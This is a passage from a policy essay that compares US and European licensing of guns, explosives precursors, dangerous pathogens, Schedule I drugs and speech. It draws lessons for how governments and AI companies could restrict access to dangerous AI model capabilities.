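Gorsuch thought the laws on habitual drunkards covered people very different from Hemani. A habitual drunkard was someone so often drunk that he had lost his reason or couldn't run his own affairs. Drinking regularly was not enough. John Adams had a tankard of hard cider with breakfast, and by some accounts James Madison drank a pint of whiskey a day. Nobody knew whether marijuana affected Hemani that badly, because the government had said it didn't need to find out.

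Legislators passed the old laws to make vagrants work, protect families' money and keep neighbourhoods free of scandal, and seldom to prevent violence. One Delaware law on bonds targeted drunkenness, swearing and blasphemy.

The Court's next objection was that Hemani lost his right automatically. Early American officials usually had to convict a vagrant, or bring a drunkard to a judge, before restricting his liberty. Under the modern law, a man loses his right to a gun as soon as he becomes a regular user, and nobody has to notify him or hear his side. The government replied that he would get a full criminal trial before going to prison. But that trial comes after he has lost the right, and on the government's reading the jury would not have to consider whether he was dangerous.

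Finally, the Court doubted that drug users were an especially dangerous class. The ban takes its list of drugs from the Controlled Substances Act, which restricts drugs for many reasons unrelated to violence. Federal prosecutors had largely stopped pursuing marijuana users, and 40 states allow some marijuana use, which weakened the government's claim that millions of users were unusually dangerous. Gorsuch repeated Justice Amy Coney Barrett's warning, written when she was an appeals judge, that a power to label any group dangerous could "quickly swallow" the Second Amendment.

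The Court held only that these problems together were fatal. It didn't decide whether the lack of a hearing would have been enough, and it said in a footnote that legislatures may still be able to disarm classes of people who present "a special danger of misuse". According to Spencer Fane's *Status Is Not Dangerousness* (2026), the Court objected less to disarming dangerous people than to letting the government declare a class dangerous without proof. That seems right, although the proof could still be about the class. Congress could collect evidence that users of a particular drug are unusually violent and bar all of them from having guns.

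The justices who wrote separately disagreed about more than the vote suggests. Samuel Alito, joined by Elena Kagan, would have decided the case only on the ground that habitual drunkards were far more incapacitated than Hemani. Clarence Thomas joined Gorsuch's opinion but doubted that Congress has the power to punish someone for possessing a gun merely because it once crossed a state line. If he is right, the whole federal list of prohibited groups may be unconstitutional, including the ban on gun possession by violent felons.

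Ketanji Brown Jackson also joined the opinion but, with Sonia Sotomayor's support, wants to abandon the historical test. She would have courts again ask how heavily a law burdens the right, how important the law's purpose is and how well the law serves it. She argues that the majority already did this when it asked whether drug users are really dangerous.

The decision leaves open whether the government may disarm addicts or people who are high at the time, and whether it may prosecute someone with evidence that his drug use makes him dangerous or that a certain drug makes everyone who takes it dangerous. CBS News' *Supreme Court poised to weigh legal battle over federal gun ban* reported a Justice Department estimate that prosecutors charge about 300 people a year under the drug provision, so the ruling directly affects few defendants.

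### Felons with no record of violence

*Hemani* distinguished felons from drug users because a felon is convicted in court before he loses the right to own a gun. But the conviction may have nothing to do with violence. In 1995 Bryan Range pleaded guilty in Pennsylvania to making a false statement to get food stamps. He served no time in prison, but the crime carried a maximum sentence of five years. Federal law therefore barred him from owning a gun for life, although no court had considered whether he was dangerous.

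In *Range v. Attorney General* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government couldn't apply the ban to Range. The Fifth Circuit reached the same result for a man convicted of failing to pay child support. The Eighth and Ninth Circuits, however, have upheld the ban even for non-violent felons. Jackson cites the Third and Fifth Circuit cases in her *Hemani* opinion to show how differently judges read the same history. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, the Fourth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits also apply the ban categorically, while the Sixth and D.C. Circuits allow individual challenges. Somebody with Range's conviction could therefore go to prison in California for keeping a hunting rifle, which Range may do in Pennsylvania.

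The Eighth Circuit defended the categorical rule partly because it didn't want courts to examine the ban felony by felony. It also relied on old laws that disarmed whole groups, such as Native Americans, religious minorities and people who refused to swear loyalty. Those laws show that legislatures once disarmed people by class, but many were based on prejudice, so they are a poor reason to trust legislatures with that power today.

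The Sixth Circuit took a middle position in *United States v. Williams* (2024). It presumes that felons are dangerous but lets them rebut that presumption, which will be very hard for someone convicted of a violent crime. This would let people like Range keep their guns without requiring the government to investigate everyone convicted of burglary.

One weakness is that a felon who keeps a gun may get to make this argument only as a criminal defendant, with years in prison at stake. Range avoided that by suing before he bought a gun.

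The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. In January the Fifth Circuit (2026) reversed the conviction of Charles Hembree, who had an earlier conviction for possessing methamphetamine. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court in April to review that ruling. The justices have turned away most appeals brought by felons. On 16 November they rejected 15 gun cases, 12 of them about felon bans, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/16/2026* (2026). They were scheduled to consider 14 more challenges to the federal ban on 4 December. Declining to hear a case doesn't mean the Court agrees with the result, so the lower courts remain divided and the outcome for now depends on where a felon lives.

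### Applying to get the right back

Felons aren't supposed to need a constitutional lawsuit to regain their gun rights, because a section of the Gun Control Act, 18 U.S.C. 925(c), lets anyone in a prohibited class apply to have them restored. But ABC7's *Justice Department creates a new pathway to restore gun rights* (2026) notes that since 1992 Congress has effectively barred the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives from processing the applications.

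For more than thirty years, people in the prohibited classes could apply to the bureau for relief, but it wasn't allowed to consider their applications. Thomas Bean, a Texas gun dealer convicted in Mexico of bringing ammunition across the border, went to court to get around this. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that the bureau's failure to act on his application wasn't a refusal, so a judge couldn't review it.

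The Justice Department revived the procedure for restoring firearm rights in August 2026 with a rule that lets the Attorney General make these decisions. The rule took effect on 21 September (Josh C, 2026, *DOJ Sets Start for Federal Firearm Rights Restoration Program*). The department planned to start with invited applicants on 25 September, then accept the first 5,000 applications from the public on 4 November and another 500 in January. These places cover a tiny fraction of the people affected, since Shannon and colleagues (2017) estimated that about 19 million people in the United States had a felony conviction in 2010.

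*The Federal Firearm Rights Restoration Program Rule*, from the Justice Department, requires applicants to submit fingerprints, court records, sworn statements from three referees, and criminal records from everywhere they have lived or been arrested in the past 25 years, or since turning 18 if that is more recent. The Attorney General may grant relief only if the applicant is unlikely to endanger public safety and relief wouldn't be against the public interest. He can consider the facts of the crime, behaviour in prison, threats, drug use, mental health and what the local police say.

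The rule also sorts applicants into classes before anyone looks at them individually.

| Applicant's record or status | When the presumption against relief ends |
|---|---|
| Homicide, rape, robbery, burglary, arson, domestic violence and similar crimes | Never |
| Drug dealing, threats of violence, explosives offences, some gun offences | Ten years after the sentence ends |
| Most other crimes punishable by more than a year | Five years after the sentence ends |
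| Still in prison, a fugitive, or in the country illegally | When the status ends |

While the presumption lasts, an applicant can overcome it only by showing "extraordinary circumstances". People who use only marijuana are exempt from the presumption against drug users.

Range would probably do well under this rule, because his crime was long ago and nonviolent. But a man who committed a burglary at nineteen would have to show extraordinary circumstances even at sixty. The rule therefore answers only part of the complaint that a ban ignores how people change. It does let officials consider more than the name of the offence, including, for most applicants, years of conduct since their conviction.

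### Bans on a kind of weapon

American law also bans some weapons for nearly everyone. Since 1986, federal law has barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns, however good their records. In *Heller*, the Supreme Court indicated that governments may ban "dangerous and unusual" weapons, but not those in common use for lawful purposes.

On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court heard two cases about bans on semiautomatic rifles such as the AR-15, one in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and the other in Connecticut. Eleven states and Washington, D.C., have such bans, according to the campaign group Everytown, cited in Missoula Current's *Supreme Court appears split over AR-15 ban in gun rights case*. Defenders of the bans argue that the rifle lets one person kill many people quickly. Opponents reply that millions of Americans own one lawfully. In a survey of more than 51,000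 adults, 25% of gun owners said they had an AR-15-type rifle.

Several conservative justices seemed sceptical of the claim that governments can't ban a gun in common use. Barrett told the challengers' lawyer that it was hard to say what his test would allow a government to ban. The test also makes a ban's legality depend on timing, because a state can prevent a weapon from coming into common use there by banning it on the day it appears, but may be unable to ban it ten years later.

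A decision is likely by June 2027, according to McGuireWoods' *SCOTUS Firearms Developments Set to Reshape Regulatory Landscape*. Cook County has asked the Court to dismiss its case as moot because the original challenger has withdrawn, but a dismissal wouldn't end the Connecticut case.

### Whether permits reduce deaths

Researchers have studied which gun laws save lives, although courts don't decide these cases on that basis. Some of the best evidence concerns permit-to-purchase laws, which require a buyer to get a licence before getting a handgun. Connecticut adopted one in 1995 that required a background check and safety training, and Missouri repealed its own in 2007.

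Rudolph and colleagues (2015) compared Connecticut with a weighted mix of other states that matched its earlier homicide rates. They estimated that the law reduced gun homicides by 40% over its first ten years and found no similar fall in non-gun homicides. McCourt and colleagues (2020) followed the state until 2017 and estimated a smaller reduction of about 28%. They also estimated that gun homicides in Missouri rose by about 47% after the repeal.

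Deaths moved in opposite directions when one state adopted a permit requirement and the other dropped it, which is encouraging. But the evidence covers only two states, and the estimates depend on how closely the comparison states match what would have happened without those changes. Missouri loosened other gun laws in the same period, and homicides in St. Louis rose sharply after 2014 for reasons that may have little to do with permits.

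McCourt and colleagues found no comparable benefit in Maryland and Pennsylvania from background checks that came without a licence. If that difference is real, other parts of the permit process are useful besides the check on the buyer's record. Having to apply in person may put off people who buy guns for someone else, and the delay may help people in a crisis, whether or not officials can predict who is dangerous.

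Some evidence also supports banning a class. In 1991 California stopped people with recent convictions for violent misdemeanours from buying handguns. Wintemute and colleagues (2001) compared people refused under the new law with similar people who had bought a handgun shortly before it. The buyers were about 30% more likely to be arrested for a new gun or violent crime. The law covered a narrow class whose members had a relevant conviction, so the result is little evidence for or against bans on drug users or foreigners.

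The evidence on carry licences favours the discretion that *Bruen* took away. In the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, the research organisation RAND gave its highest grade to the evidence that shall-issue laws increase gun homicides, and a lower grade to the evidence on purchase permits. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019) estimated that ten years after a state made it easier to carry guns, its violent crime was 13% to 15% higher than it would otherwise have been.

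This doesn't prove that officials with discretion were good at spotting dangerous applicants. May-issue states often approved very few people, and having fewer people carry guns could produce the same result even if officials chose at random. Licence holders also may not have committed the extra crimes themselves. Donohue and colleagues later found that gun thefts in large cities rose by about a third after right-to-carry laws, probably because more people were carrying guns or leaving them in cars. An AI company with many honest licensees has a similar problem if thieves can take over their accounts.

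### How far the reasoning applies to AI

Very little of this law applies to AI. The government had to justify disarming Hemani because he had a right to a gun. If Congress barred marijuana users from a model that writes exploits, those users couldn't rely on the Second Amendment, and a court would probably ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for the rule. A judge would also have no eighteenth-century tradition of regulating access to language models to consult. Jackson's questions about how heavy a restriction is and how well it serves its purpose would be easier to ask about AI, although no court has to ask them in that form.

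The Court's reasons for doubting the drug-user ban are useful for AI policy even without a constitutional right to access. The Court objected that Congress had borrowed a category from a law written for another purpose. AI companies do the same when they exclude applicants who haven't registered a business, since states register businesses mainly for tax and liability. The Court also asked whether the government acted as if the banned group were dangerous. That question applies to officials' actions in June, when they called foreign access to Fable 5 a security threat while other models that could reproduce Amazon's demonstration remained available.

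The objection to automatic loss is weaker for AI. A drug user might not learn that he had lost his gun rights until police arrested him. Someone refused by a model usually finds out at once and doesn't face prison for asking. But the customers who lost access to Fable 5 had no more chance to prove themselves than Hemani did.

*Rahimi* suggests a restriction that AI law could copy. A judge who found that someone had threatened to attack a hospital's computers could order AI companies to refuse him advanced cyber models for two years. American courts already limit some convicted hackers' use of computers after prison. The AI company wouldn't have to judge whether he was dangerous, but it would need a reliable way to recognise him, which it lacks for ordinary accounts. Such an order also wouldn't help against people unknown to the courts, who are most of an AI company's applicants.

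AI companies currently make less use of court records than gun sellers do. Someone convicted of a serious computer crime generally can't own a gun in the United States, even if he has never hurt anyone, but he doesn't need a criminal-record certificate to apply for Anthropic's Defense Access. If companies adopted a rebuttable presumption against people with recent hacking convictions, the history of 925(c) suggests that somebody would need the staff and authority to read their applications.

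Gun law is least helpful for the most dangerous capabilities. Its requirement of personal danger developed around handguns and hunting rifles, with which one person can kill a limited number of people. Congress closed the market to new machine guns instead of trying to sort good buyers from bad ones. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would be far more dangerous than a machine gun, so someone who accepts everything the Court said about Hemani could still support banning the model for almost everyone.

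## Licences for explosives, pathogens and drugs

Nobody has a constitutional right to keep anthrax bacteria or heroin, so governments can restrict them far more tightly than guns. But vaccine developers need anthrax, and some addiction researchers need heroin, so laws on explosives, pathogens and drugs mostly ban the material for the general public and license exceptions.

### Three regimes for bomb-making chemicals

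Explosives precursors are chemicals that people can misuse to make homemade explosives. Most have everyday uses, in products such as disinfectants, fertilisers and fuel for model vehicles. Regulation 98/2013, which applied across the European Union (EU) from September 2014, restricted seven of them above set concentrations. Professionals could still buy them, but everyone else was banned from doing so by default. A member state could issue licences instead of imposing the ban. For three of the seven, it could also opt for registration, which let shops sell the chemical to anyone if they recorded the buyer's identity.

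According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), 12 of the 28 member states had banned all seven chemicals for the public by February 2018, and eight licensed all seven. The other eight combined methods, and six of those used registration for at least one chemical.

Registration did worst. People planning suicide attacks didn't mind giving their names, and after attacks investigators reportedly found many attackers registered under their real identities. The police often couldn't see the entries in time, and most countries inspected the registers only sporadically. One country carried out more than 250 checks and found breaches in over a quarter of them.

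Across the EU, fewer than 1,000 people applied for licences in about three and a half years, and authorities granted fewer than 500. The success rate ranged from 1% in one country to 86% in another. Some authorities granted a licence unless they had a reason to refuse, while others refused unless they had a reason to grant one. The European Commission thinks this could explain the gap. Applicants may also have differed between countries, but the figures suggest that the burden of proof affects how many applications succeed.

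A common reason for refusing a licence was that a weaker, unrestricted product would do the job. Those refusals were based on what the applicant needed, not on whether the applicant was dangerous. Some countries didn't systematically check criminal records.

Bans and licences both seem to have made the chemicals scarcer. Twelve national authorities, about 70% of those that reported on the question, said availability had clearly fallen. In one country, police cases involving precursors fell by a third. Some shops stopped stocking the chemicals even where licensed customers could have bought them. Licence applications fell after the first year, probably because hobbyists had switched to something else.

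None of this shows which regime prevented more attacks. Much of the evidence about attacks is classified, and the rules were only a few years old. Deaths in attacks that involved explosives precursors rose significantly after 2013. Between November 2015 and May 2017, a series of attacks involving homemade explosives killed at least 195 people, many of them by gunfire. The rise may be due to a growing threat rather than a failure of the rules.

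The clearest success came from a shop assistant's suspicion rather than a licence. In 2015 a German store reported an odd purchase of explosives precursors, which helped the police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. The buyer had reportedly given a false identity.

### Why the EU ended registration and kept licences

The old regulation left a large gap because it didn't define a professional user and treated every company as outside the general public, even if the company's work had no use for the chemical. Attackers bought restricted precursors by falsely claiming to be professionals. Before his 2011 attacks in Norway, Anders Breivik had registered a farm company as a front, which made his large orders of fertiliser look normal.

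The European Commission considered abolishing licences as well as registration, but decided this would be "too radical". It saw licensing as a fair balance between security and legitimate use, and thought it encouraged buyers to choose safer products. The support for this view was weak, since it came largely from the authorities that ran the licences, only six of which described their schemes as efficient. But so few licences existed that a full ban would have removed very little risk.

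The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced the old rules in February 2021.

| | Regulation 98/2013 | Regulation 2019/1148 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted chemicals | Seven | Nine |
| Sale to anyone on a register | Allowed for three | Ended |
| Licences for private buyers | Possible for all seven, at any strength | Possible for four, within upper limits |
| Professional buyers | Undefined | Defined, and the seller must check them |

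Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide at concentrations up to 12%, for example, but a private buyer needs a licence for anything above 12% and up to 35%, and may not buy anything stronger. The regulation's stated reason for its upper limits is that the risk above them "outweighs the negligible legitimate use". In the cost model's terms, the benefit to private users is so close to zero that even good screening isn't worth its cost.

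A licensing authority must now consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker one would do, how he will store it and whether he has a criminal record. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that his purpose is legitimate. The applicant therefore has to show need, and the authority can refuse him on fairly weak evidence of danger. Member states can still choose not to issue licences at all.

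Professionals can still buy precursors more easily than licensed hobbyists. The seller has to ask who they are, what their business does and what they will use the chemical for, but no authority assesses them first. Hübelbauer (2026), in *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status*, argues that this imbalance still helps people buy precursors under false pretences. He contrasts it with the rules for commercial explosives such as dynamite, whose buyers must hold a licence and get official approval for transfers, usually in a document that states the quantity, route and dates.

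Applying those rules to precursors would be expensive because so many ordinary products contain them. It also wouldn't stop insiders from stealing them. The main suspect in the foiled 2024 plot against Taylor Swift's Vienna concerts allegedly stole chemicals from a former workplace.

The EU may change its rules against homemade explosives again. *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a page on the Norwegian EU law tracker Europalov, lists a revision in preparation and a consultation that ran from March to June 2025.

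### Britain's licence for private buyers

Britain kept its licences after leaving the EU, and they cover poisons as well as explosives precursors. A private buyer who has a regulated chemical without a licence can get up to two years in prison. The Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors* (2023) describes the process. Applicants pay £39.50, prove their identity and address, and have somebody countersign the form. Officials check their criminal records and health. A licence lasts up to three years, and each seller records the purchase on the back.

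In separate guidance, the Home Office says applicants must show a need for the chemical and declare every conviction, including old ones that British law would normally let them leave out, though not every conviction counts against them. Officials automatically refuse anyone who wants a chemical for a job that a safer product can do, such as unblocking a drain, and do not refund the fee.

The rules treat foreigners differently without banning them. Anyone who isn't a British citizen must supply a certificate of good conduct from their own country's police, and some Europeans who live outside Great Britain must send a new one every six months. The rules use nationality much more narrowly than the June 2026 order does, because they change what evidence a person must give but still let them give it. A refugee, though, may have no safe way to ask their own country's police for a certificate.

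The Home Office's guidance doesn't give the number of applications or refusals. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether British officials are nearer the 86% or the 1% end of the European range, or how often they refuse somebody for a reason other than the drain.

### Who may handle dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American microbiologist with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post and misled the supplier about the laboratory that would use them. Possessing the bacteria wasn't a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. The US Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens, and it extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

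The resulting scheme, the Federal Select Agent Program, covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and plague. A laboratory must register with the health or agriculture department, list the agents it will hold and the work it will do, submit to inspections and name an official responsible for compliance. Each person who will have access then needs a *security risk assessment* from the FBI. The FBI mainly searches government databases using the applicant's fingerprints and personal details, and doesn't interview applicants or judge their character. Approval lasts up to three years.

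Part of the assessment checks whether a person belongs to a banned category. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime for a "restricted person" to possess a select agent, and Congress copied most of the restricted categories from the list of people barred from having guns.

| Restricted person | Does gun law have a matching class? |
|---|---|
| Someone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | Yes |
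| Someone under indictment for such a crime | Partly: he can't acquire a gun but may keep one |
| A fugitive from justice | Yes |
| An unlawful user of a controlled drug | Yes |
| Someone in the country illegally | Yes |
| Someone committed to a mental institution or formally found mentally incompetent | Yes |
| Someone dishonourably discharged from the armed forces | Yes |
| A national of a country that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless a permanent resident | No |
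| A member or agent of a terrorist organisation (added later) | No |

The government must refuse anyone in these classes. An applicant can appeal if the FBI has confused him with somebody else or misread his record, but not by arguing that he is harmless. A microbiologist with a twenty-year-old conviction for tax evasion can't work with plague bacteria, and neither can an Iranian postdoctoral researcher on a student visa, however well their colleagues know them. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Hemani* doesn't help a scientist who uses marijuana, because he has no constitutional right to possess the bacteria.

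The health or agriculture department may also, at its discretion, refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation or of acting for a foreign power. Reasonable suspicion is the lowest of the usual standards of proof, but it still requires evidence about the particular person. The licence therefore combines bans on whole classes of people, which an applicant cannot rebut, with a may-issue test of individual danger. Nobody can apply unless a registered laboratory wants them, and this serves as the showing of need.

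The FBI refuses very few of the people it assesses for access to dangerous pathogens. By 2009 it had completed roughly 30,000 assessments and found about 200 restricted persons, well under 1%. Around 15,000 people then had access, at about 400 facilities. The rate may be low because restricted persons don't apply, or because laboratories turn them away first. It doesn't show how many of the 200 would have done harm.

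The programme also made research more expensive. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. Scientists kept publishing, but each paper on a live select agent took between two and five times as much research funding. Some of that increase could have other causes, because the government spent heavily on biodefence in the same years and new laboratories take time to produce results.

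### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and seventeen fell ill. The FBI first spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He was innocent, and the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

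Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the same laboratory for decades. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone. It relied on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask in his care, his unexplained hours in the laboratory at night, and his attempts to mislead investigators.

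No court tested this evidence. More than 100 people had access to material from the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and found in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the flask as a source but didn't prove it. The committee thought the science alone couldn't settle where the spores came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests.

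The case is still a serious warning about insiders. The letters contained the Ames strain, which investigators traced to fewer than twenty laboratories. Even if Ivins was innocent, the spores very probably came from a place where only approved staff could reach them. If he was guilty, the restricted-person classes would not have stopped him, because he had no conviction and had never been committed to a mental institution. He kept working with dangerous pathogens until late 2007, more than four years after the FBI's screening began.

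A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later read his sealed medical records. They found a long history of mental illness, along with burglaries and obsessive behaviour that he had described to people who treated him. The panel thought the Army would have had grounds to deny him a clearance if it had followed up the available information. The panel was probably right, but it was looking back at a known suspect. Punishing laboratory staff for getting treatment also gives them a reason to avoid it.

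The government considered imposing a single psychological screening programme on every laboratory. In 2009 its biosecurity advisory board recommended against this, partly because there was little evidence that screening could predict who would misuse a pathogen. In 2012 officials instead created a top tier of select agents, which includes anthrax, and required only the laboratories that hold these agents to assess whether staff are suitable, both before granting access and afterwards. Staff must also have a way to report worrying behaviour, including their own.

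These reforms leave most of the judgement to the employer, who sees the person every day. Anthropic similarly relies on employers for background checks, but federal inspectors also check how a laboratory with top-tier agents vets its staff. I think the emphasis on continued observation is the most useful part of the reforms, though no one has measured whether it works. Attacks like the one in 2001 are so rare that ten years without one would be almost no evidence that it does.

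### Research inside the Schedule I ban

The US Controlled Substances Act puts the most heavily restricted drugs, such as heroin and LSD, in Schedule I. The law describes them as having a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use in the United States. Doctors can't prescribe them, and ordinary possession is a crime. Researchers registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can still work with them.

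For most drugs in the lower schedules, a doctor's ordinary registration covers research. Schedule I research needs a separate registration and a written protocol that states the drug, quantity, purpose and security arrangements. The health department judges whether the researcher is competent and the study has merit. The DEA assesses the risk that drugs will be diverted from the laboratory, often visits the site, and checks for problems such as drug convictions and false statements on the form.

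This licence covers the person and the use together. A pharmacologist with approval to give small doses of one drug to mice can't decide on her own to give a different one to people. Approving each project gives officials much better evidence of need than a job title would, but a researcher has to seek approval again when a promising result suggests a new experiment.

Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers had reported to her institute that getting a new DEA registration took more than a year, and that adding a drug to an existing one was also slow. Some of that time is spent on university committees and state licences rather than at the DEA. Nutt, King and Nichols (2013) argued that such rules had held back neuroscience and new psychiatric treatments for decades. Their argument is plausible, but it is hard to estimate how many studies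 were never started because of the rules.

A trial of marijuana for veterans with post-traumatic stress shows how other permissions can add to the delay from registration. The Food and Drug Administration cleared the trial in 2011, but it then needed an extra federal review that applied only to marijuana, and a supply from the one farm the government allowed to grow the plant for research. The DEA approved the trial in 2016, and the first patients enrolled in 2017.

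Research is still possible under the ban. The DEA said that the number of people registered to research marijuana and its extracts rose from 384 in January 2017 to 542 in January 2019.

### Banning a class of molecules

A chemist can slightly alter a banned drug and sell the new molecule before the government lists it. Prosecutors can use a 1986 law against such analogues, but they have to convince a jury each time that the new substance is substantially similar to a banned one in its structure and in its actual or claimed effect. Expert witnesses disagree, and the result in one case doesn't bind the next jury.

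The DEA used to schedule variants of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that kills in tiny amounts, one at a time. In February 2018 it temporarily put all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The definition depends on chemical structure, so it covers molecules that nobody has yet made. Fentanyl itself stayed in Schedule II, because hospitals use it. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, made the class ban permanent and applied the long mandatory sentences for trafficking fentanyl analogues to the whole class.

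The class ban seems to have changed what traffickers sold. According to a 2021 GAO report, law enforcement found these variants about 90% less often in the two years after the temporary order than in the two years before. China's 2019 ban on fentanyl-type drugs as a class probably contributed to the drop. But American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022. Traffickers didn't need new variants because they could sell fentanyl itself, which was already illegal without a prescription.

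Critics of the Act objected that a molecule's structure does not reliably predict how dangerous it is. Some molecules in the class may have no effect, and early tests suggested that at least one might work like naloxone, the drug that reverses an overdose. A 2021 proposal from the Biden administration would have created a faster way to take harmless substances out of Schedule I. Congress left that out of the Act, so officials have to use slower general procedures.

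Congress made research easier for Schedule I drugs in general, not just the fentanyl class. If certain federal departments fund or run the study, or if it is part of an authorised drug trial, a scientist who already holds a Schedule I or II research registration can begin 30 days after notifying the DEA. If the scientist has neither registration, the DEA has 45 days to approve an application for such a study or start proceedings to refuse it. Colleagues can work under one researcher's registration, and someone who is already studying a drug when the government bans it can continue while applying.

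Under these changes, a scientist with a registration and federal money can start if officials do not respond within 30 days. Previously, she had to wait until they acted. The 30-day rule does not apply to self-funded researchers. The government gives up little by not checking the federally funded scientist again, because it has often checked her already through the grant and the earlier registration.

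The EU is considering a similar combination for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* reported in November 2026 that two European Parliament committees had backed a ban on "designer precursors", which have no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. Universities and companies could still work with some of them after notifying the authorities or getting a licence. The Brussels Times' *EU Council backs targeting drug precursors in sweeping crackdown* reported that EU governments also want an effective ban, with exceptions for very specific uses. Parliament and the governments still have to negotiate the final law.

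### What is different about AI

A company that hosts an AI model can supervise a licence far more closely than any of these authorities. A chemical supplier can't see what a customer does with a chemical after the sale, and a laboratory inspector checks the stored pathogens a few times a year at most. Anthropic or OpenAI can record every request and answer, unless it has agreed not to keep a customer's data. Either company can also cut off an account in seconds. The DEA can suspend a researcher immediately only if it finds an imminent danger, and someone must then collect the drugs.

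This makes it reasonable to license people to use AI on weaker evidence than they would need to work in a plague laboratory, at least where misuse takes many steps. But the European registers show the risk of relying on records alone. A log of an attacker's requests can help stop an attack only if a person or a program reads it in time and can act on it.

Misuse is harder for an AI company to catch than for a shop selling chemicals, because exploits and model weights can be copied. A bomb-maker who uses up his chemicals has to buy more, which gives a shop another chance to notice him, but someone with a working exploit can keep using it and send it to a thousand others. Stolen model weights are worse, because the thief can keep getting new answers from the model and the company has no account to close.

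Of the three materials, pathogens are the most like AI capabilities in this respect, because someone can take an invisible amount from a flask and grow more without changing the number of vials. This is one reason the rules for anthrax restrict so carefully who can enter the room. But a thief still needs equipment and skill to keep bacteria alive, and select agent approval doesn't control what people know. A biology model that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous gives users that knowledge, which they can keep without stealing anything.

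The test that European and British officials apply most often is whether a weaker product would meet the applicant's need. An AI company could easily apply the same test to a weaker model. This is a better test than whether the applicant seems trustworthy, because the company can check the answer by running a sample of her work on its ordinary model. The company would need to repeat the test, since a new ordinary model may be able to do the task within months.

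Class bans are harder for AI companies to copy. A chemist can tell from a drawing whether a molecule belongs to the fentanyl class, before making any of it. An AI company has to decide from a few lines of text whether a request is for developing an exploit or testing a fix, and two competent reviewers may disagree. Companies could reduce the problem as the HALT Act did, by keeping the class ban broad and letting people who have already been vetted get permission quickly. For example, a security researcher with an approved government grant might start work 30 days after notifying the company unless it objected. The company would have to be confident that it could spot a bad applicant within those 30 days, and I doubt it could for a model that could help design a pandemic virus.

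## Licences for speech and software

A licence to handle anthrax lets a scientist do something that would otherwise be a crime. American courts take nearly the opposite view of a licence to speak, because people may normally publish without asking anyone. An official who can refuse permission to publish imposes a *prior restraint*, a restriction that stops expression before it reaches an audience. If a newspaper prints a libel, the victim can sue and a court decides who was right, whereas a licensing system keeps the work unpublished until the author persuades an official or a judge.

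Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, though some are upheld. A government that licensed access to AI models would face this presumption if using a model counts as speaking or receiving speech. Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't, because the First Amendment restrains only governments.

### Film censors and the burden of proof

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in his Baltimore cinema without doing so. The state admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) reversed the conviction. States could still make cinemas submit films in advance, but only under these safeguards:

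- The censor must prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The justices distrusted censors because a person whose job is to censor may care less about free expression than a judge does. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, but in the one case with known dates, the first ruling took four months and the final one took six. A cinema owner rarely has enough at stake in one film to fight for that long, so a wrong refusal could easily become permanent.

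According to the Free Speech Center's *Freedman v. Maryland*, every state that still censored films, except Maryland, stopped within two years of the ruling. Maryland rewrote its law to comply and continued censoring films until 1981.

The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 had none of these safeguards. Anthropic had to apply for permission, the Commerce Department had no deadline, and the department ended the only lawsuit brought by a customer by withdrawing the order. Under *Freedman*, the government would have had to start the court case itself, and quickly. The Supreme Court has since exempted permit schemes from these requirements if they don't depend on the content of speech, such as permits for large events in parks. A licence that depended on whether someone wanted answers about viruses or exploits would be hard to describe as content-neutral.

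### When a ban is safer than a licence

Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, banned all private structures on public property, including newspaper vending boxes. After a court rejected the ban, the city let its mayor refuse annual permits for the boxes or grant them on any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". He had to give a reason for a refusal, but he could simply write that a box was "not in the public interest". The *Plain Dealer* newspaper sued without applying for a permit.

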